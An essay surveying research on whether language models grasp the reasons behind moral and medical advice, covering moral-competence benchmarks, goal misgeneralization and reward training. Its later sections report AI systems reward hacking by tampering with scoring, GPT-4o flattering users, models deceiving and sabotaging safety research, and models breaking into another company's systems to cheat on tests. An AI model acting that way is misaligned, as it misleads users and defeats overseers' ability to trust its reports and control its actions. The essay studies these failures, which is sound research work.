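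A language model learns from advice and the reasons for it at the same time, since a web page that tells kidney patients to avoid ibuprofen often explains why. The model therefore has the wording of the reason before it has ever advised anyone. This leaves open whether it has learned anything more than the wording.

One reason to think imitation can teach understanding is that few explanations recur word for word. When a pharmacologist reasons in writing about how an unfamiliar drug would affect the kidneys, a model will predict her next sentence better if something inside it connects drugs, blood flow and kidneys roughly as she does. But much explanatory writing is easy to predict without understanding it. "It is important to weigh the benefits against the risks" fits into almost any article about any drug, and a model can improve its predictions by learning where such sentences usually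 go. Imitation training rewards both kinds of learning, so we have to examine a model's behaviour to find out which kind it has done.

### The facsimile problem

Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues, including Joshua May, published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature* in 2026. They build on the distinction between moral performance and moral competence, and count a model as competent only if it produces morally appropriate outputs because of the morally relevant considerations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the terms "performance" and "competence" to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished what speakers know of their language from how they use it. In people, competence often explains performance. A child who has never heard of a "wug" can still say "two wugs" because she knows how plurals work.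 Haas and colleagues argue that we can't assume competence explains a language model's moral answers, and call this the facsimile problem.

Other researchers describe the problem in slightly different ways. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, it is the difficulty of knowing whether a model is reasoning or reproducing patterns from its training data. If that is the whole problem, new questions should help tell the two apart. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), the problem is that nothing in a model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to reflect. New questions help less here, since an unfamiliar process might also handle them well. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) focuses more on the possibility that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning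 without having stable commitments, which one could check by asking the same question in several ways.

An unfamiliar process seems the least worrying of these. A pocket calculator divides numbers differently from a schoolchild, and people don't object. If a model took account of the right reasons by a process that no human brain uses, calling it a "facsimile" would be unfair.

The roadmap proposes tests that are hard to pass by copying. According to the UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues want adversarial questions that models haven't seen before and that make it hard to guess what the questioner wants to hear. In one of their examples, an infertile man and his wife use artificial insemination with sperm from the man's father, so the child he raises is also his half-brother. The case is described in many of the same words as incest, but no relatives have slept together, so a model that condemned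 it as incest would be responding to the words.

Examiners should also ask each question in many versions, with some changes that ought to affect the answer and some that ought not to. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week should make no difference. Examiners should vary the format too, because researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Haas and colleagues admit that no clever question will remove the further difficulty that moral norms differ between cultures and between areas of life.

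May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he says future ones might. There have been few tests for it. *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, found that existing evaluations mainly check whether models reach the same judgments as people.

### Features buried in detail

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning as well as the verdicts of six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. Their first experiment used twelve short dilemmas from published research. In one, a clinic could adopt digital records that save time but make some elderly patients uncomfortable.

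The models and 22 members of the public answered the same five questions: which features of the case matter morally, how much each one matters, why it matters, what the person should do, and what else it would help to know. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each question. The researchers converted these choices into a score $\beta$ for each model, with the public's answers fixed at zero. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is then

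$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}$$

No model did significantly worse than the public on any measure. Four did significantly better at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.33, which means judges would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. This is a little more impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had picked the best of four to six human answers to each dilemma for the comparison.

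The second experiment used twelve new cases that no model could have seen in training. The researchers removed morally loaded words and left in irrelevant details, so the models had to work out for themselves which details mattered. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 0.14 to −0.35, or from winning about 53% of comparisons to winning 41%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.21 and DeepSeek V3 scored −0.14. Claude and Gemini were also significantly worse at weighing the features. But all six models did about as well as the public at explaining why the features they had listed mattered.

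These three models could give a reason for whatever they had noticed, but they were worse than ordinary people at noticing. They were closer to the reverse of Aristotle's learner, who can see what is fair but can't yet say why.

It isn't clear what caused the drop. The new cases were both unfamiliar and cluttered, so the models may have lost the benefit of having seen the old ones, or the clutter may have distracted them. The judges may also be unreliable. In the second experiment, professional philosophers' answers did no better than the public's. Perhaps philosophers are no better at this, or perhaps judges from the general public don't always recognise good moral reasoning.

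### A thousand dilemmas

For *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 dilemmas in which a model either advises a person or acts on its own. They asked 53 experts in moral philosophy to write marking schemes, with 23,018 criteria in all. Each criterion is weighted from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically detrimental.

The researchers ran 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas: three versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, three Gemini 2.5 models, two open models from OpenAI, DeepSeek's V3.1 and R1, and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. An AI judge graded their thinking traces, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, or summaries of them where the developer keeps the full traces private.

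| What the criteria covered | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Helping with the decision | 50.1% |
| Logic: explaining how the considerations bear on one another | 47.9% |

The paper's text gives an even lower figure for logic, 41.5%, but the scores it lists for individual models average 47.9%. Those scores range from 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.1% for the larger Qwen3 model. In a case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who rely on the tutor may think less for themselves and so do worse in their next tournament. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it should give "a balanced analysis that considers multiple ethical frameworks" but never reached any practical options. That phrase would suit any dilemma, so it is a good example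 of using the language of ethical reasoning without giving reasons.

Still, it is hard to say what counts as a poor mark. To check the marking schemes, the researchers had expert philosophers write high-quality analyses of 30 cases, arguing for opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. Since even these analyses fell far short of a perfect score, a model that also falls short may not be reasoning badly.

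Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that much of the shortfall comes from how the models were tested. The philosophers had listed everything a good answer should cover, while the models had written ordinary answers, which leave things out. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write the same kind of list for 100 cases, those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6%, 88.0% and 89.0% of what was in the human lists, up from around 70% for the same models' ordinary answers.

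Zhu and Lazar also found fault with MoReBench's human-written criteria. A criterion might combine two requirements, such as considering whether a plan is "suitable and humane". When human and model criteria made much the same point about the same answer, judges passed the answer 81.4% of the time under the human wording and 89.4% under the model's. Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% of human criteria that broke MoReBench's rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

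This shows that the original marks were too harsh, but is weaker evidence that the models reason well. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, captured 81.2% of the human lists, and Llama 3.1 8B captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the rewriting, Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, within a point of GPT-5.4. Either these small models are about as good at moral reasoning as much larger models, or the revised test measures something that is easy to pick up. Zhu and Lazar lean towards the first explanation, but accept that writing lists shows knowledge rather than the ability to organise an argument.

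The second explanation seems at least as likely to deserve attention, because a general criterion is easier to satisfy with a stock phrase. Suppose a marking scheme for the dying kidney patient requires the assistant to say that protecting the kidneys no longer matters much, because the patient has only days to live. A more general criterion might require only that it consider the patient's prognosis. An assistant that always writes "your prognosis should also be taken into account" would meet the general criterion but not the specific one.

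The models' lists partly support the same conclusion. In 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the philosophers did. But the models' lead came largely from advice about how to reason, such as framing the dilemma in a balanced way or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers made slightly more unique points about consequences, harms and benefits, 917 to 878. The models did add some substance, raising deception or manipulation 185 times where the philosophers hadn't, while the philosophers raised it 23 times where the models hadn't.

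### Newer models

Lazar, who is more optimistic than most, concludes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that developers have solved or could solve the problem of reasoning well about a single written dilemma. Part of his evidence comes from *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, in which Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on buried features with eight newer models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.20, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Nemotron 3 Super and Gemma 4 31B.

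Each model listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, first with the case alone and then with an emotional short story, extra details or an unrelated chat added as a distraction. The two lists had an average similarity in meaning of 0.80 to 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what those features were about. A very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, did much worse, so the measure can detect failure.

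Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same vague list for every version of a case. The newer models' results are also less impressive in comparison with the 2025 experiment because the researchers removed morally loaded words in 2025, whereas in 2026 they had GPT-5.4 write the cases and kept those with the most clearly moral vocabulary. The newer models can evidently ignore irrelevant details around a clearly labelled moral problem, but this doesn't establish that they would notice an unlabelled one.

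Two other results suggest that labels matter. Zhu and Lazar report that Shaw and colleagues (2026) shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30% with irrelevant emotional material, some of which Kilov and colleagues reused. A model might therefore still list the right features while its verdict changes. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) compares dilemmas that state a person's demographic group with otherwise identical ones where the model has to infer it. Harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points when the label was missing, even where the model inferred the group correctly. The rise is modest, but someone who treated people fairly because fairness matters wouldn't need the label.

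Nearly all these models had also been through reward training, so we can't credit or blame imitation alone. Lazar describes one experiment that includes a base model, which has only been through pretraining. He, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered by how much good or harm is at stake. To invent an example, one ladder might run from curing one person of blindness to curing a million. The models chose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times over. A model should choose curing a thousand people over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses curing ten.

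The best models scored between 70% and 80% for this kind of coherence, and the base model, GLM 4.5 Base, scored 10%. Some of that gap may only reflect how bad base models are at answering direct questions. But a low score is also what one would expect from a model trained to predict the writing of millions of people, because nothing in that training makes it settle on one person's ranking. Lazar suspects that later training brings out one of the many characters the model can imitate. The better models were less coherent about statements unlike those in their later training, so he wonders whether they go back to imitating many people there. He hasn't yet tested this.

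### Whether people do the same

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, propose that people, too, mostly act by completing patterns they have learned of what is appropriate. A guest at a funeral, for example, rarely reasons about how loudly to talk. On this theory, she answers something like "what does a person like me do in a situation like this?" much as a language model predicts the next word, and acts on the answer. *A Guide to the Theory of Appropriateness Papers* applies the idea to much of human thought as well as social behaviour. Haas co-wrote both the theory and the *Nature* roadmap, so she presumably sees no conflict between them.

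If the theory is true, "it only completes patterns" is a bad objection to language models, because it would also apply to most of what people do. But this doesn't improve a model's understanding. Plato's two doctors could both be completing patterns and still differ. The slave doctor's pattern links the fever directly to the usual remedy, while the free doctor's includes the cause of the fever, so he changes the treatment when the cause is different.

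The phrase "a situation like this" also doesn't specify which resemblance matters, and that is the hard part. The dying patient resembles other kidney patients, who shouldn't take ibuprofen, but also other dying people, who should have whatever makes them comfortable. Both patterns are familiar to a doctor, and she can see which one matters here if she knows what the rule about ibuprofen is for. Leibo and colleagues could reply that choosing between patterns is just more pattern completion. Perhaps it is, but then the theory covers both understanding and mere habit, and we still need another way to tell them apart.

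Huck Finn is similarly awkward for the theory. His society had taught him what a boy like him does about a runaway slave, and he did the opposite. Saying that he followed a different pattern, such as what a friend does for a friend, doesn't explain why Jim's plight would make that pattern the stronger one, and it is easy to give this kind of explanation afterwards for anything anyone does.

The theory does give us a reason to think less of some people's explanations. When a nurse explains sensibly why a patient shouldn't take ibuprofen, we usually assume she understands the reason. But if people learn explanations the way they learn how to behave at funerals, some nurses who talk about blood flow have only learned what nurses say, and a hospital that wanted to be sure they understood would have to test them on new cases too.

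### Imitation and the criteria for understanding

A pretrained model does badly on Plato's first condition, having a definite goal. Its training rewards it equally for accurately continuing a quack's leaflet or a doctor's, so if it aims at anything, it aims at matching the text. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations helps, just as an apprentice benefits from watching only good doctors. But the model is still scored on how well it matches the demonstrator, whose concern for the patient affects the score only through the words in the demonstration.

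Models do much better at giving an account. They can list most of what matters in a written dilemma and say why it matters, which the slave doctor could not do. But Plato wanted an account that guides the work, and Shafiei and colleagues' result suggests that a model's concern for fairness sometimes doesn't guide its work. Experiments that intervene on a model's reasoning or examine its internals could test whether its stated reasons are the ones it acts on. They would also help with Martin Davies's test for tacit knowledge, because the lists of features might survive distraction through a shared mechanism for recognising harm or through a habit of listing much the same things every time.

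Hills's hardest requirement is to draw the right new conclusion when a relevant fact changes. Kilov and colleagues' 2026 experiment changed only irrelevant facts, so even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that a model meets this requirement. The ladders come closer, since each rung changes how much is at stake, and even the best models scored well short of full marks on them. The ladders are still a crude test, because adding more of the same good is a simpler change than specifying that a kidney patient has only days to live.

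Brandom's scorekeeping is difficult for a base model for a different reason. The model is trained to continue text by people who contradict one another, and no single speaker could be entitled to all their claims. It can simulate a speaker who keeps track of their own commitments, but the next prompt may require a speaker with the opposite commitments.

Burnyeat thought that habituation teaches people to enjoy acting well by having them do it. The girl splits her own cake and in time finds that she likes sharing. Imitation training also leaves this out, because the model only learns to predict what other people have written about sharing. Even in fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce answers that somebody else gave. It doesn't learn from its own answers until reward training.

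## Systems trained by reward

In reward training, a model learns from the rewards its own answers receive. People learn this way too, and the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes a case in *After Virtue* (1981). An adult wants to teach chess to a child who would rather have sweets, so the adult gives the child sweets for playing and more for winning. While the child plays only for sweets, the child has a reason to win but no reason to win fairly. MacIntyre hopes the child will in time find reasons in the game itself. He writes that a child who cheats after that "will be defeating not me, but himself or herself".

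MacIntyre calls the sweets an *external* good of chess. Prestige and money are also external, since chess only happens to bring them and there are always other ways to get them. *Internal* goods come only from playing chess or something very like it. *Missing the point?* (2026), a University of Edinburgh blog post, gives tactical awareness and a kind of strategic imagination as examples.

Medicine fits the distinction somewhat loosely, because many people are healthy without ever seeing a doctor. But health is the purpose of medicine, whereas a good rating for medical advice is like the sweets, because anything that pleases the rater will earn it.

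The adult couldn't learn much about whether the child had come to play for the game by watching it play for sweets, since a child who loves chess and a child who loves sweets may make the same moves. The adult could stop the sweets, but the child might keep playing in the hope that they would return. Stronger evidence would be the child choosing a hard opponent over an easy win, or asking after a defeat where the game had gone wrong. A desire for sweets could explain any one of these behaviours, but it is harder to explain all of them that way.

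### Goals that earn the same reward

The difficulty with the chess child is general:

1. Reward training scores a model's answers, whatever the model's reasons for giving them.
2. Two models with different goals may give the same answers to every question in training.
3. They then earn the same reward on every question.
4. So the rewards give no basis for favouring one goal over the other.

Suppose that developers train the medical assistant on 1,000 questions, and each answer earns 1 or 0. On 980 of them, the best advice for the patient's health is also what the patient would like to hear. On the other 20, a patient with kidney disease pleads for ibuprofen. The average reward depends on what the assistant aims at and on who does the marking:

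| The assistant aims at | Doctors mark the answers | Patients mark the answers |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's health | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Pleasing the patient | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pleasing whoever is marking | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the 20 pleading patients, every entry would be 1.00. With them included, the doctors give higher marks for health than for pleasing the patient, but the patients give higher marks to the flatterer. Extra questions therefore help only if they are marked correctly.

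An assistant that aims to please the marker is harder to detect, because it earns full marks in both columns and more questions wouldn't lower its score. If the doctors sometimes made mistakes, an assistant that anticipated those mistakes would outscore one that cared about health.

The argument leaves open the possibility that reward training produces a system that aims at health. When several goals earn equal reward, other factors, such as which goal is easier to learn or what the model picked up in pretraining, determine which one the system adopts. Those factors might favour health, but a perfect training score isn't evidence that they did.

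Systems trained by imitation have the same problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a study of models trained on labelled chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. The models had partly learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the best-known demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play the video game CoinRun (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). A character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, it was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin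 and ran to the end of the level.

A count of coins can hide this failure. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent didn't seek the coin out and mostly picked up coins that happened to be on its way. A medical assistant could likewise give a lot of good advice while pursuing another goal, because good advice often serves other goals too.

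More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the same share as the pleading patients in the example above, agents became much better at going for the coin. Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level and then went for them wherever they were placed.

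Sometimes it isn't even clear what a system should have learned. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. That was a mistake only if the researchers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things, and its training fit either goal.

Their keys-and-chests game is the closest parallel to the kidney patient's case. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always useful. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though it had no use for the spares. An assistant that protects the kidneys of someone with days to live makes the same mistake, since it keeps pursuing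 a means that no longer serves its end.

The reward can encourage a system to treat a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will help them get it. A doctor who gave top marks to every answer that protected the kidneys would be training an AI assistant to treat kidney function as the goal.

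These agents had no information about the world outside their games. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about health before anyone rewards it, so unlike them, it could also fail by knowing what the value is and pursuing something else.

### Approval as the reward

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model many people used in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to flatter users. It endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

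In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and called the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

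Like the reward, the tests before release gave too much weight to what users liked. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users liked it.

In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the agent learned to pursue something else that correlated with it. GPT-4o's case is more like the column of the table where patients do the marking, because some of the reward went to the wrong answers. This case is therefore weak evidence about what GPT-4o understood, since even a model that could tell help from flattery would have drifted towards flattery if flattery scored higher.

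### Cheating knowingly

There is better evidence that a model can know what people want and still pursue a high score instead. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, describes it in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. On some programming tasks, models tampered with the scoring or looked for stored answers instead of doing the work. An early version of OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, perhaps because it could see exactly how the tasks in the second set were scored.

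After o3 had produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. The question is somewhat leading, but o3 wasn't simply agreeing with an accusation, because on some other tasks it reliably answered that its actions were what the user intended. It seems to have known the user's goal without adopting it.

Instructions made little difference to how often the model planned to cheat. METR ran one task 20 times with each of several prompts, and Rogero reproduces the results. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs both under the original prompt and when the prompt asked it not to cheat. The figure was 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended, though that is a difference of only three runs. It was still 70% when the prompt explained that the code would help scientists working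 on Alzheimer's disease.

METR had also paid people for good scores on its tasks, and it knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. This comparison slightly understates how much people cheated, because they had easier ways to do it, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

The models received no reward for their scores in METR's tests. METR attributes their cheating to a habit learned in training, much as a child who has often cheated at chess to win sweets might still cheat when no sweets are offered.

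In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on its real coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests (described in Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). According to Rogero, the misbehavior included deception and sabotage of safety research, and further training on human feedback removed it from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

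Anthropic reduced the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Nobody fully understands why this works, and the method has gaps, but the result suggests that what a model learns from being rewarded for cheating can depend on what it has been told about the cheating. Perhaps a model that isn't told cheating is acceptable learns that it is the kind of system that does what it knows is forbidden.

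The effect doesn't appear everywhere. Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on models with public weights. They got the models to cheat consistently in most set-ups, but the wider misbehaviour varied a lot. One small model misbehaved in 71% of runs on one test but about 15% overall, and most other models misbehaved less.

Newer models still cheat. Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of danger from advanced AI, finds that models now cheat in more sophisticated ways. He finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. In the most serious case he describes, from July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's computer systems, apparently to cheat on tests OpenAI had set them.

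### Changing what the marker wants

An assistant that aims to please its grader will look good as long as the grading is good. Researchers can test for this goal by changing a model's beliefs about what the grader wants and seeing whether its behaviour changes too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran this test on versions of o3 saved at different points in its reward training.

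They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other read the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, on a programming task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. They broke it this often:

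| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy in the right-hand column kept its word 91% of the time, so anyone who tested only that copy would have thought it fairly honest. The experiment is a bit like telling the chess child that the sweets now go to whoever loses gracefully, then watching whether the child starts to lose.

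Højmark and colleagues used thousands of documents instead of a line in the instructions because they worried that a capable model would recognise such a line as a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted, which is the tendency they were trying to measure.

They also used minor preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. During training, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and even (fictional) European law. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents set two of these other parties against each other, so it is unlikely that the later versions had simply become more suggestible. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward hack was also far more responsive to the grader than the original. For one coding habit, swapping the grader's preference changed its behaviour by 86 percentage points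 on average, compared with 33 for the original.

These results come from only one training run, on mostly short programming tasks, and the saved versions had no safety training. The documents may also have had side effects, since both early copies broke fewer promises than the same version had before reading any documents, perhaps because the documents kept mentioning honesty. A model could also follow the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding being changed, so the results don't show that o3 wanted reward for its own sake. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the late version kept its promises because it valued honesty.

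### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that a system trained by reward need not end up wanting reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever in the system led to it. For example, a trainer might press a button each time a robot puts rubbish in the bin. The robot is attending to rubbish and bins at the time, so the button strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and put it away. It may later work out that the button changes its behaviour, but nothing has made it want the button pressed. Predicting that it would want button presses is no more justified than predicting that a robot trained in a blue room would want blue walls.

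Turner's argument allows that a system could acquire the value itself, as MacIntyre's child may come to love chess, but it doesn't guarantee this. Turner points out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, the agent may learn to head for red objects. The CoinRun agent, which fits his account well, learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

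Some people dispute how widely the argument applies. Turner added a note in 2023 restricting it to one family of training methods. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, records the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target.

Language models raise a more specific worry because they have already been trained on text about tests, graders and rewards. Turner's robot had never thought about the button when its training began, so there was no such thought to strengthen. If a language model reasons during training about what the grader rewards, and this helps it score well, the reward will strengthen that habit too. Turner acknowledged that he hadn't yet analysed what pretraining would change, and Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that it may change a good deal.

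### What outcomes can teach

Learning from results has a clear advantage over imitation because it can reveal why a method works. Plato's slave doctor copies the whole treatment and may never learn which part cures the patient. A doctor who tries different treatments and follows her patients might notice that their kidney tests get worse after ibuprofen and after naproxen, but not after paracetamol. She would then know something about the cause that she couldn't have learned by copying prescriptions.

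To learn this, she needs cases in which the possible causes occur separately, like the few CoinRun levels with the coin in an unusual place. If everybody who took ibuprofen also took the same antibiotic, she couldn't work out which drug did the harm, however many patients she saw. Even from varied outcomes she may learn only part of the explanation, as doctors did when they prescribed aspirin before Vane discovered how it works.

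The medical assistant is usually in a worse position than this doctor because its training doesn't include what happened to the patient. A person or another model rewards it right after reading its answer, while the damage to a kidney may show up months later in a clinic that has no contact with the developers. The assistant therefore learns from how its advice looks to the grader, which teaches it medicine only to the extent that the grader knows medicine.

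Developers could reward the assistant for the results of patients' kidney tests a year later, but that would be slow, and a good test result is only part of health. In programming and mathematics, developers can reward a model quickly by checking the work itself, so models may well learn more there about why methods succeed. But a program can pass the check without doing the job, and the cheating METR found was on programming tasks.

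### Acting from a practice

In *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, Peli Grietzer suggests that the problem is giving AI systems goals at all. He argues that rational people act from *practices*, a term he takes from MacIntyre. A practice includes ways of acting and standards for judging them, and it tends to sustain itself. A good mathematician tries to advance mathematics by doing excellent mathematics, whereas someone who cared only about how much truth other people believed might also consider fraud, bribery and threats.

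Grietzer's slogan is "promote x x-ingly", so that an agent who values honesty promotes honesty honestly. He sketches a rule for choosing actions, which for honesty could take this form:

$$U(a) = f\big(h(a)\big) + g\big(H(a)\big)$$

Here $h(a)$ is how honest the action $a$ is, and $H(a)$ is how much honesty to expect from the agent's later actions if it does $a$. Both $f$ and $g$ have an upper limit, and the limit on $g$ is lower, say 3 compared with 10 for $f$. A frank answer might score 8 + 1 = 9. An outright lie that guaranteed perfect honesty afterwards would score at most 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent wouldn't tell it. But the agent might choose a slightly less frank answer that made it likely to be much more honest later, which would score 7 + 3 = 10.

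An agent like this would have no reason to hack its reward, because a tampered score doesn't help someone who wants to program well, just as a stolen queen doesn't help a child who wants to play chess well. Grietzer's proposal therefore describes fairly clearly what it would mean for a system to adopt the value its work serves. It also implies that such a system shouldn't cheat even when cheating would increase its reward, which can be tested.

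The rule is practical only if acting well usually leads to more good action in future. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition. It is plausible for mathematics, and he quotes Terence Tao's observation that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics. It is less obvious for kindness, since unkind people sometimes take advantage of kind ones, but Grietzer needs only that there are nearly always some very kind actions that also encourage kindness.

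Grietzer's weakest premise seems to be that this way of acting comes naturally to AI systems. He thinks training will tend to preserve it, because when a system succeeds by acting honestly, the success reinforces its honesty. But reward training reinforces whatever the grader scores highly. In an appendix, Grietzer suggests that a reward model, probably based on a language model, could rate how well each action exhibits the quality in question. An honest system and one that is good at getting high honesty ratings could then earn the same reward throughout training, and the problem with the chess child would return. He does require the ratings to capture a concept natural enough for the training to generalise, but whether they would do so is still in dispute.

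A reader commenting on The Gradient's newsletter page asks why, if machines have forms of excellence of their own, these should match human virtues. Grietzer could answer that people would choose which qualities to reward, so machines would not be left to find their own. The outcome would then depend heavily on how well people can recognise those qualities. Even for computer code, METR found that telling a clever solution from a cheat sometimes took close knowledge of the task and a careful reading of the program.

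## Training on reasons as well as behaviour

A developer could train a medical assistant to advise kidney patients using answers that only say "take paracetamol, not ibuprofen", or answers that also explain how ibuprofen affects the kidneys and why that matters to the patient. Both assistants would probably do well with ordinary patients. If the one trained on explanations did better with unusual patients, that would be some evidence that it had learned what the advice is for. OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained models on reasoning about how to behave, and Anthropic has compared this with training on good behaviour alone.

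### Policies and their purposes

Safety training used to teach a company's policies only indirectly. People or other models consulted a policy when they marked answers, and the model being trained had to infer the policy from the marked answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the policy itself. The developers put the relevant policy into a model's instructions and collected answers in which the model reasoned about it. They then deleted the policy and trained the model on its own reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall the policy unprompted. Finally, they trained it further using rewards from a model that could consult the policies.

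In OpenAI's published example, a user asks in a simple letter code how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing them. The model, o1, decodes the message, notices the trick and writes "Let's check the policy". It concludes that the user wants help with wrongdoing, which the policy disallows, and refuses. The published reasoning never mentions what the policy is meant to prevent. The example shows that o1 could apply a rule to a disguised request, but it doesn't show that o1 was unaware of the rule's purpose.

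Learning to reason about safety doesn't guarantee safe answers. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small "student" models on safety reasoning written by seven "teacher" models. The students still gave some unsafe answers, often with safety reasoning attached. The researchers also asked for eight answers to each harmful request. For many of the requests that had first drawn an unsafe answer, more than half of the eight were safe.

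The unsafe answers seemed to be left over from before the students were trained. On those answers, the trained student's internal state stayed closer to the original model's. Pathmanathan and Huang cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark, by picking the answer for which the two models' internal states were least similar. These students were much smaller than o1, but they show that a model can learn to write the right sort of reasoning before that reasoning reliably controls its answers.

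Anthropic put more weight on explanation in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Askell and colleagues keep a few absolute prohibitions, such as giving serious help with a biological weapons attack, but they generally prefer good judgment to rules and try to explain the rules they do have. They want Claude to understand its situation so well that it "could construct any rules we might come up with itself". A medical assistant that met this demanding standard could work out for itself both the ban on ibuprofen and its exceptions.

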